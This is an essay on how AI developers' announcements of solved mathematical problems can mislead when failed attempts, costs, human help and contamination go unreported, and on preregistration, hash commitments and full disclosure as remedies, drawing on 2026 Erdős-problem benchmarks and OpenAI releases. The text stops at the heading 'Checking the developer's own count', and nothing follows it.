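# Preregistered challenge problems as a guard against cherry-picked AI achievements

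## What a cherry-picked AI result is, and what fixing a test in advance means

AI developers publicise the hardest problems that their systems solve, such as theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These announcements shape what governments, investors and other researchers believe the systems can do, but they often omit how many problems the developer tried. Cherry-picking means reporting only the successes from a larger set of attempts. A preregistered challenge problem is one proposed guard against it. Before any system makes an attempt, somebody publishes the problem, the standard for judging an answer and a commitment to report the outcome. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces preregistration to clinical trials. Psychology and neighbouring fields adopted it later, after other researchers had failed to reproduce many of their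 published findings.

Most of the recent AI cases come from mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that little of the public evidence comes from controlled conditions, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". For instance, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" in August 2026 without giving the number of problems attempted.

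### Ten solutions and an unknown number of attempts

A hypothetical company announces that its AI system has solved ten open problems, and all ten solutions are correct. The company gave the system 500 problems, with one attempt at each. The system had a 2% chance of solving each problem, so it would solve 500 × 0.02 = 10 on average. A rival with a far stronger system tries ten problems and solves all ten. Both companies could publish the same announcement if neither said how many problems it had tried.

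| Problems tried | Problems solved | Success rate | True rates that fit the count (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 10% to 34% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

Readers of the announcement see only the column of tens. They don't see the denominator, the number of problems or runs attempted, so they can't calculate a success rate.

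A success rate of 2% is realistic for the recent past. In a social media post in January, Tao (2026) pointed to a public log of attempts on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In the log, the best language models had a success rate of one or two percent. Systems have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 of the 4,000 problems attempted, about 9%, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

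A single success is even easier to get. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98, so 100 independent attempts give the company at least one solution to announce with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 500 attempts, the probability exceeds 99.99%. The same calculation applies, less exactly, to 100 runs at one problem. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on a problem, so the runs are not fully independent and the real chance of a success is lower.

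From the ten solutions alone, a reader can infer that the system could solve at least ten problems of this sort, which is useful to know. But the reader can't infer how the system would do on another problem, or whether it is better than a competitor's system with five announced solutions, since the competitor may have tried only six problems. The reader also can't infer whether the system is improving. If the company announces 20 solutions next year, the system's success rate may have doubled, or the company may have tried 1,000 problems with the same success rate as before.

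Even when the denominator is known, the 2% is only an average. It could come from a 20% chance on each of 50 easy problems and no chance on the other 450. Tao saw something like this in the January log, where the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems. The 2% figure is accurate, but it would badly mislead someone with a hard problem.

### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is a claim that a system did something at least once, such as "This system proved a theorem that nobody had proved before." A rate claim is a claim about how often a system succeeds on a stated class of problems under stated conditions, such as "This system proves one in fifty open problems of this kind, at $100 an attempt, without human help."

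Tao's essay illustrates the difference between an existence claim and a rate claim by writing the general claim about AI and mathematics as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank. Filling every blank as weakly as possible gives little more than an existence claim, which one good example can establish. A rate claim, with numbers in the blanks, needs much more evidence.

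Reporting only successes undermines a claim about how often an AI system succeeds. Ten reported successes are consistent with a success rate of 100% or 0.2%, depending on how many failures the company leaves out. The claim that the system has produced a correct proof still holds, because unreported failures don't make a correct proof wrong.

An important exception arises when the check on each answer is fallible. Suppose the system produces 500 wrong proofs and a referee passes 2% of wrong proofs. The referee will then accept ten proofs, all of them wrong. The more attempts a developer makes, the more reliable the check has to be before a handful of accepted answers shows that the system has solved anything.

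Which claim matters depends on the decision. One verified success may be enough for someone asking whether any AI system can now do something, perhaps something dangerous. Anyone who means to rely on the system needs to know how often it succeeds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out three requirements for rate claims: a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. A list of successes contains none of the three. The usual problem is that the public mistakes a developer's existence claim for a rate claim, though no one has said anything false.

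### What would count against a claim

A capability claim is falsifiable if someone can name, in advance, an outcome that would count against it. "AI will one day prove this theorem" is not falsifiable, because its defender can answer every failure with "not yet". "This system will solve at least 50 of these 500 problems, at no more than $100 each and with no human help" is falsifiable, because it would be false if the system solved only 49. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) similarly requires a test of a capability claim to have a defined condition, a success criterion and a documented failure boundary.

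The criterion has to be set beforehand because people can otherwise fit it to results they have already seen. Suppose the invented company sorts its 500 problems into 25 subjects of 20 problems each, and the system has a 2% chance of solving each problem, whatever the subject. There is still about a 79% chance that it will solve two or more problems in at least one subject. The company can then report, with correct arithmetic, that its system solves at least 10% of open problems in, say, graph theory, even though the figure is due to luck and the company chose the subject after seeing the results. If it had named graph theory before the attempt, the same two solutions would have been much better evidence, because it would have had one chance at such a result rather than 25.

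### Four faults that critics run together

Tao lists four things that announcements often leave out: the number of attempts, the human scaffolding, the computing power used, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Each omission undermines a different part of a claim, and a developer can correct one without correcting the others. They are therefore better considered separately, though critics tend to treat them as one complaint about hype.

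The problem with the invented example is that it hides the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Failures can go unreported without any intent to deceive. As Tao explains in his January post, a person or company that makes no progress on a problem has little incentive to report it, and reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media.

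Contamination is the presence of the answer, or something close to it, in a model's training data or in material that the model can look up. A developer who disclosed all 500 attempts could still mislead readers if the system had retrieved some of its answers instead of working them out. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had solved ten Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in the literature (Binder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). According to Scientific American, AI's early help with the Erdős problems was mostly a souped-up literature search.

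Contamination also comes in degrees. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques, which can amount to legitimate research, and they concede that experts may find it hard to place a given proof on it. Testing on open problems, as their benchmark does, rules out a complete published solution but not a nearly complete one.

Undisclosed human help makes it unclear who did the work. A mathematician who suggests the approach, notices the flaw in the first draft and tells the model where to look next has supplied part of the proof, so the achievement belongs to the person and the system together. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the people behind these results are likely to be mathematically sophisticated, and that the prompts and exchanges have mostly stayed private, so outsiders cannot tell how much human insight guided the search.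 A specialist can also help before the first prompt by guessing which problems are ready to be solved.

When developers don't disclose what a result cost, readers can't tell whether it shows a routine ability or an expensive one-off. Using the patchy data that the developers release, Binder estimates that computing cost an average of about $110 per problem for nine solved problems. The estimate for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is $2.7 million, about 25,000 times as much.

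Hiding failures also makes solutions look cheaper than they were. If the invented company pays $100 for each of its 500 attempts and gets ten solutions, it spends $50,000, or $5,000 per solution. If it publishes only the cost of the successful runs, readers will think each solution cost $100, one-fiftieth of the real figure.

### The basic terms

Preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of what researchers will test, how they will judge it and what they will report, made before they know the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, written for the behavioural sciences, lists three features: researchers specify the plan in advance, post it where others can find it before they observe any outcome, and report every analysis they planned. Full reporting lets readers count the successes against all the planned analyses, and a plan does not guard against cherry-picking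 if its author may quietly abandon it after a bad result. Researchers can still report unplanned discoveries if they label them as exploratory, as Vaccaro proposes.

An open challenge is a fixed set of problems, posed by someone other than the entrants, that anyone who meets the rules may attempt. The main difference from preregistration is that entrants don't set their own problems, whereas a company can preregister a test it designed for itself.

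In a blind test, the entrants do not know the answers, the graders do not know whose answer they are grading, or both. First Proof, a 2026 series of mathematics tests for AI, has used both kinds of blinding. The contributors had solved their problems but had not posted the solutions anywhere, and in the second round the referees judged the proofs double-blind.

A harness is software that splits up a problem, calls an AI model many times and checks its work. The same model can perform differently in two harnesses, so a claim about "the model" is usually a claim about the model and harness together. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, every model works in the same published harness, which gives it a command line, a text editor and a way to delegate to copies of itself. The harness stops each attempt at $300 or 72 hours of working time.

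A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. This almost removes the need to rely on the tired referee in the invented example. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so Bloom, who curates the website that collects the Erdős problems, reviewed the benchmark's machine-written statements himself. A formal proof also doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve, who helped it, or what the search cost.

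People who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy. Vaccaro, writing about behavioural experiments with AI agents, and Adamczewski and Bloom, writing about mathematics, want testers to fix the test before anyone attempts it. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), asks developers to publish the record behind their results, including the prompts, time, estimated cost and number of comparable problems their models failed to solve. A third view is that a landmark result can stand on its own because, as Binder says of mathematics generally, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven".

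## The case for fixing the problems before the attempt

People who want testers to choose the problems in advance usually begin with how poor the current evidence is. Tao complained about uncontrolled evidence in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He adds that the AI industry has financial reasons to pursue easily quoted achievements, and that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true.

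Tao's lecture is about what mathematicians should value. He raises the evidence on capability mainly to set it aside, naming First Proof as an exception to the general lack of controls, and does not propose preregistration. Adamczewski and Bloom design a test based on his complaint. They argue that fixing the problems and the spending limit in advance, letting nobody guide the model and reporting every result deals with every omission he lists except contamination, so they use open problems to deal with that. They also complain that nobody had systematically run different models on the same problems, so nobody knew when models first became able to solve them or which model was best.

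Of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and the other four solved none. No company would put these failures in an announcement, but reporting them lets a reader work out that a solution costs roughly $10,000 at this success rate.

The announcements have grown much larger since the lecture. OpenAI's October release, nicknamed "Mathpocalypse" according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), contained 722 papers. This time the company disclosed how many problems it had attempted, which is an improvement, but disclosing the number afterwards doesn't show whether it chose the problems, the budget and the grading before it saw any results.

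### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration, but few have adopted it. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) in *Reproducibility*.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed a two-part form. Before training a model, the researcher states the question, the data and the measure of success. Before testing it, the researcher describes the finished model and says whether they have already looked at the test data. Six doctoral students tried the form while building a model to predict depression in teenagers, and all but one saw clear value in it. The interviewers then asked what they would do if the model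 did worse than expected on the test data. Half described changing the model and testing it on the same data again, which makes the new score look better than it should unless they report the earlier tries. The sample was tiny, but these students had just heard an explanation of preregistration, and Hofman and colleagues attributed their answers to a misunderstanding of the rule, not a wish to cheat.

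Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams go further and call for a preregistration mandate in AI research. They worry that policymakers can't tell which findings are reliable, and they want reviewers to be able to distinguish predictions from explanations devised afterwards. One of their examples is a 2010 economics paper that governments used to justify austerity and that later researchers failed to replicate. The causes were missing data and calculation errors, so the example is a better argument for open data than for preregistration. They concede that a mandate would need the agreement of publishing venues and reviewers. Even then, it would not bind a company that announces its results on its own website, as OpenAI did with its ten advances.

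Vaccaro's proposal, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers experiments on how AI agents behave. To show how much a researcher's choices can affect results, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for discarding outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than people typically do, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report three models that all show anchoring and appear to have done a careful replication.

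An early objection to preregistration came from Horton (2023), who argued in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a registry works for traditional experiments because each one has a high fixed cost. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, Horton wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Horton preferred to make experiments so easy to repeat that anyone could check whether a small change in wording altered the result. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions until one works, and preregistration limits that search now that cost does not.

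Vaccaro and Horton are partly addressing different questions. Vaccaro is right that cheap runs increase the need for a rule. But Horton's remark about incentives suggests that cheap runs also make the rule harder to enforce, because a secret trial run costs almost nothing, and Vaccaro's reply doesn't solve that problem. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning no longer make the cost argument in the main text. They accept that researchers can try many prompts and report the favourable ones, and they recommend testing many variations and publishing all the code. Vaccaro points out that published code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the versions that the researcher abandoned.

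The objection is weaker still for claims about AI capability. Outsiders can check a one-dollar experiment on a public model by rerunning it, but they can't do that with an unreleased model, and few could afford to repeat a search like the one on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### What the plan has to fix

A capability test needs a somewhat different plan from a behavioural experiment. The plan should fix at least eight things, each to prevent a different manipulation.

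| What to fix | What the tester could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Exact problem statements | Drop the problems that went badly, or count an easier reading of a vague one |
| Model version | Try several models and name only the best, or switch to a better one midway |
| Budget for each attempt | Keep spending on a problem that looks close to a solution |
| Number of attempts | Repeat a problem until one attempt succeeds, then present it as the only one |
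| Permitted human help | Steer the model towards an approach and credit the model with the idea |
| Grading rule | Pick the measure or pass mark that flatters the answers |
| Stopping rule | End the test just after a success |
| Duty to report failures | Publish nothing if the result is bad |

Even mathematical problems can be vague. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741. Part of the problem refers to "density" without saying which kind. The agent disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open. A developer who hadn't chosen a reading in advance could have announced either a proof or a disproof. For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose one version of each ambiguous problem beforehand, usually the hardest.

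A model's name is often not specific enough either, because a provider can change the model offered under the same name. Vaccaro therefore asks for the exact version and the date of access, along with the full text of every prompt.

Adamczewski and Bloom's budget rule excluded their most famous result from the score. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so they metered it at an older model's prices. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had really spent $545 to $572. During this run the model disproved Erdős problem 1 at a cost of $405. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". If they had not set a limit beforehand, they could easily have persuaded themselves to count the result, since the overspending was only an accounting mistake. They also disclose that applying the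 limit afterwards at the real prices is an imperfect correction. When the model had really spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently with an accurate display.

They later made many more attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, and reported them separately. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model's score rises from two of the 68 conjectures to five, or from 3% to 7%, and the computing bill rises from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000. Both scores are accurate, but a company that could choose its score afterwards would quote the 7% and might leave out the bill.

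A rule on human help has to cover what the system may consult, as well as whether a person may talk to it. In the Erdős benchmark, the model had no internet access but did have a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) includes a far stricter proposal, the mathematician Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", named after a program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone. Sarnak would give an AI prover only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no outside data or theory, and ask it to settle the question. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a great deal of modern theory, so nearly all the difficulty of the test comes from what the system may not use.

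Changing the grading rule can completely change a result. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that uses the same data to predict the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish the first as a success without mentioning the second.

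Even when a tester reports every attempt, the rule for when to stop can bias the result. Suppose the invented company, whose system has a 2% chance of solving each problem, tries one problem at a time until the first success and publishes the full record. A success on the tenth problem gives a reported rate of 10%, and one on the hundredth gives 1%. Over many such tests the average reported rate is about 8%, four times the true one. (For a true rate p, the average is −p ln p / (1 − p).) Early successes produce very high rates, and late ones don't lower the average enough to offset them. Fixing the number of problems beforehand removes this bias.

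The duty to report failures makes the other seven effective, but someone also has to check the published result against the plan. *The preregistration halo*, by Collins, discusses a paper on research methods that described all its confirmatory analyses as preregistered. The plan didn't mention the analysis behind the title's claim, and the reviewers apparently hadn't compared the paper with the plan.

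### Room for exploration

One objection to a long list of commitments is that exploratory research would suffer. Some of the most interesting findings about AI have come from people noticing something odd while looking for something else, and a strict plan might discourage such discoveries. Vaccaro's answer is to label such findings exploratory. A plan can also contain branches. For example, a researcher can state in advance that a model scoring below 20% in a pilot will get a fixed amount of extra context, and that one scoring above 90% will get harder questions from a reserve set.

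This reply mostly succeeds, and the Erdős benchmark is good evidence for it. The extra attempts, which followed no fixed protocol, raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom published all five solutions, because a solution is of mathematical interest however someone found it, and gave up only the right to call the result a benchmark score.

Preregistration still has drawbacks. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said that it made their projects longer and more stressful, although they recommended it overall. A delay of a few months is worse in AI than in most fields, because by then the developer may have replaced the model. The label can also get lost in news coverage, because a newspaper will report that an AI disproved Erdős's first serious problem whether or not the attempt was within budget.

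### Proving a date without revealing the text

Publishing a plan in full can ruin the test, because developers can train on problems posted months ahead, and posting the answers leaves nothing to test. A forecaster may also want to keep a prediction private until the event. Both the organisers and the forecaster can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common choice). The same text always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts with the same string.

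The procedure has five steps:

1. The organiser writes out the answer or prediction in full and keeps an exact copy.
2. The organiser generates a long random string and adds it to the text.
3. The organiser computes the hash of the text and random string together, and posts it somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow later changes.
4. After the test, the organiser publishes the text and the random string.
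5. Anyone who wants to check computes the hash again and compares it with the one posted earlier.

If the two hashes match, the organiser must have had that exact text by the date of the post, because changing even one word of the answer afterwards would produce a different hash.

The random string stops other people from guessing the text. Suppose a company commits to the sentence "Our system will solve 50 of the 500 problems." There are only 501 possible numbers, so a rival who guesses the wording can hash all 501 sentences and see which one matches. If the company attaches a long random string to the sentence, the rival would have to guess the string too, which is not feasible. First Proof's organisers used encrypted answers for much the same purpose.

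A matching hash does not show whether the answer is correct, who worked it out, or whether the organiser committed to only one answer. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can post a hash for every set, wait for the results, and reveal only the set that turned out to be right, so a genuine date on a hash does not rule out cherry-picking.

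The trick matters much less for proofs. If someone commits to 1,000 attempted proofs and one is correct, they did have a correct proof on that date, which is enough for an existence claim. But the trick ruins a forecast or a claimed success rate, because that evidence depends on how many guesses the person made. The remedy is to allow each entrant one commitment under a verified name, or to require entrants to reveal all their commitments by a deadline. Anything unrevealed should count as a failure, because otherwise an entrant with a bad prediction could claim to have lost the random string.

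### Secret trial runs

The most serious objection is that a company can run the test privately before it registers anything. For example, a company could secretly try 500 problems and solve ten. It could then publish a plan to test its system on only those ten, with a fixed model, a fixed budget and a promise to report every failure. If the system solves all ten again, the company will have kept every promise in a correctly dated registration, but its published success rate will be 100% instead of 2%. A hash of the plan can't prevent this, because it shows when the company had the plan, not what it did beforehand.

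In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Hofman and colleagues ask whether the researcher has already seen the test data, though some of their students said this can be hard to answer in practice. These disclosures help honest researchers, who might otherwise not count their early runs as part of the experiment. They do little against a dishonest company. Vaccaro concedes that people can lie, but argues that a written record makes a lie riskier and easier to detect. That is true when somebody else has records of the runs, but a company that tests its own model on its own computers holds all the records itself.

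The reply therefore fails for a company that chooses its own problems, and more detailed forms won't fix that. It would be better for outsiders to supply new problems after the company has fixed its model, so that the company can't try them beforehand. Public open problems can't give this protection, since any developer can try them privately at any time. Adamczewski and Bloom provide part of it by choosing the problems and running the attempts themselves, so a developer can't drop the failures from the score. Earlier private runs wouldn't raise that score either, unless the developer had trained the model on the results.

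## The case for publishing every attempt

Readers want a register of planned tests mainly so that they can count the failures afterwards. If a developer publishes every attempt, along with its cost and the prompts, readers can count the failures without a register, so on this view advance registration is unnecessary. Publishing afterwards also doesn't delay the work, and it covers results that nobody planned. Readers can use a full record to answer questions the developer didn't address. For example, if the developer reported only a total, a graph theorist could look up how the system did in graph theory.

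Several groups published their failures in 2026, in varying detail, so there is now some evidence on how well this works.

### Early records of failure

The log that Tao cited in January is *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public online database by the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. It collects AI attempts on Erdős problems and on questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Most of the attempts used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported both that the model had helped to solve Erdős problem 281 and that the database's success rate was one to two percent. Tao thought the solution was perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving an open problem. A reader who saw the news of the solution but not the success rate would have formed a much higher opinion of the model.

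The successes were also hard to count. In the database, "solved" means only that the model produced a claimed solution. Reviewers then assign one of nine labels, and only "accepted" means that somebody has verified the answer. Even a correct answer may not count for much if it reproduces a known result or satisfies the wording of a problem without addressing what its author meant. Contributors also decide what to try and what to submit, so the success rate covers only the attempts they logged.

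In a more systematic trial, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits the agent with solving four open problems by itself, or 0.6%. The total is 13, or 1.9%, including problems whose solutions were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* explains that an AI screened the answers before human experts evaluated them. Any correct proof that the AI wrongly rejected would therefore have counted as a failure.

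Tsoukalas, Kovsharov, Shirobokov and colleagues came closer to full disclosure in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (May 2026). Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, tried all 353 Erdős statements available in Lean and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Trying every available statement left them little room to choose flattering ones, and Lean checked the proofs.

The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 8.9%, but the 492 were a favourable selection. *OEIS Open* (2026), which used the same conjectures to test language models, describes how Tsoukalas and colleagues chose them. They started with 2,649 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons. If the agent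 had tried all 2,649 and proved only the same 44, its success rate would have been 1.7%. Nobody knows what the rate on the full list would have been, but 8.9% is probably too high an estimate. Readers can see this because Tsoukalas and colleagues disclosed the selection, so the case is good evidence for the disclosure view even though the 8.9% is easy to misread.

Detailed results also let other researchers compare systems. *h1* (2026) compares a new theorem prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems, using the published success rates and costs. For comparability, it follows Tsoukalas and colleagues in reporting cost conditional on success, which leaves out problems that a system never solves. On problem 125, all 16 runs of the new prover ended in timeout errors, so its cost on this measure is undefined even though the runs cost money. The published costs also exclude the cost of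 AlphaProof, a separate program that the fuller version of the Nexus agent uses.

### Ten results in August

OpenAI published a formal proof of each of its ten results of 1 August, along with the model's own account of how it had found the argument. It also estimated that the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. But it did not disclose how many problems the model had attempted.

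The programmer Simon Willison (2026) immediately pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving, and asked to see the prompts. Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result, which is ten times OpenAI's figure. His mistake suggests that even voluntary cost disclosures are easy to misread.

In a Mastodon post a month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems". This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and has no named source. If it were true, the success rate would be 2%, the same as the invented company's. If failures cost as much as successes, each solution would have cost about $10,000 instead of $200. OpenAI could have settled the matter by stating how many problems it had tried.

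### The release of 6 October

For its next large release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Each group covers one problem, sometimes with several closely related papers (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). The success rate should therefore be calculated from the groups, which gives about 9%. Using the manuscripts instead would give 18%.

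OpenAI described about 63% of the groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, according to Leech and colleagues. About 42% came with a complete formal proof. One could calculate at least four different success rates from these figures.

| What counts as a success | Groups of results | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
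| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete formal proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

For a mathematician who wants to know how likely the model is to settle a problem, the 5.9% is a better guide than the 9.3%. The last row is the most cautious but probably too strict. Many results lacked a formal proof only because OpenAI hadn't finished translating them into Lean, and it promised to add more.

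OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others within days. The withdrawals alone hardly affect the overall success rate, which would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2% even if they removed three whole groups.

Errors that nobody has found yet could matter more. About half the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to Liu. Some also depend on each other. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, relies on two other new results in the same release. An error in either of those could invalidate its proof. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu describes as one of "our systems", found mistakes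 in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. The theorems may still be true, since authors can often repair a mistake in a proof.

An earlier collaboration gives some idea of how far a developer's count of solutions can differ from an outsider's. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) introduces a set of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, a field that uses algebra to study counting and arrangement. From July, OpenAI tried its internal models on the set and sent back proposed solutions to 21 problems. The mathematicians who posed the problems considered ten of the solutions genuine. It would be a mistake to assume the same proportion for the October release, because a computer has checked many of its proofs. But when a result has only a written argument, a company's claim of a "full solution" still needs checking.

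### How the model produced the results

OpenAI outlined its method. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

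One of the most famous results was the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, a large step towards the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's notes in the repository exclude this result from the standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more computing. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do with one prompt and three hours.

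The three-hour average also covers only the successes. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The failures may have cost more, because a model can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise keep going until it reaches a limit.

### Why 9.3% is hard to interpret

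The success rate depends heavily on which problems went into the 4,000. Suppose 1,000 were fairly accessible and the model solved 30% of them, while the other 3,000 were hard and it solved 2.4%. That makes 300 + 72 = 372 results. If OpenAI had left out 2,000 of the hard problems, the same model would have scored about 16%. If OpenAI had added another 4,000 hard ones, the score would have been just under 6%. A reader can't correct for this without knowing what the problems were and how OpenAI chose them.

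Published success rates vary a great deal. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The fivefold drop is more likely to reflect very different sets of problems than a decline in OpenAI's models, but the percentages alone can't confirm this.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. "A single prompt to a single agent" describes how the model produced a successful result, but not how many times OpenAI gave the model the same prompt. If the model got one run at each problem, its success rate per run was 9.3%. If it got three independent runs, a rate of 3.2% per run would produce the same total, since 1 − 0.968^3 is about 9.3%. The difference matters a lot to someone planning to pay for one run.

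Researchers don't agree on how to count broken runs either. *h1* counts errors as failures, so its 16 timeouts on problem 125 give a score of 0 out of 16. Adamczewski and Bloom, in their extra runs, leave out attempts that ended because of infrastructure failures. Both rules are reasonable, because a crash can be bad luck unrelated to the model, or it can happen because the model ran something impossibly slow. A developer who has already seen the results can pick whichever rule gives the higher score.

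### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI prepared the October release with advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but with its agreement they formed an independent, unpaid group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that AI companies are free to ignore the group and will probably try to use its advice for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain when companies do badly.

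At the time, OpenAI had announced that it had many new results without giving details. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the release. OpenAI adopted some of them in full and others in part.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |
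| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number attempted |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no explanation in its announcement |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for ten results |
| Report the time and estimated cost of each result | Published estimates of computing use, in terms of ChatGPT Pro |
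| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Did so for about 42% of the groups, with more to follow |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Fund work to help people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* opens with the first and most far-reaching request, objecting that the wider scientific community has no access to these models. The group is concerned mainly with human understanding of mathematics rather than the measurement of AI. OpenAI replied that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release the model behind the results.

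Still, accepting the request would have made success rates much easier to check. In the combinatorics test, the organisers gave the public model GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem, and none of its answers passed their checks. OpenAI's internal models produced ten genuine solutions. The organisers could judge those proofs, but they couldn't rerun the internal models to find out how often they succeed. If OpenAI had waited until it released the model, anyone with enough money could have repeated the attempts.

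OpenAI's reply is reasonable in part, because a company has to test a model before releasing it, and mathematics is a good way to do that. But a company can run those tests privately. OpenAI's reply doesn't address the stronger argument, which is for waiting to announce the results.

The recommendations also don't include publishing every attempt. The group asks for prompts, time and cost only "for each result released", so a company could follow this advice fully without publishing anything about an individual failure. The group also asks for the number of failures on problems "of comparable difficulty", which leaves the company to decide which problems are comparable. Nobody can measure the difficulty of an open problem directly, and a problem the model failed to solve will seem harder than one it solved. A company could therefore leave many of its failures out of the count in good faith.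 A list of every problem attempted would be better, because readers could judge the difficulty for themselves.

### Checking the developer's own count

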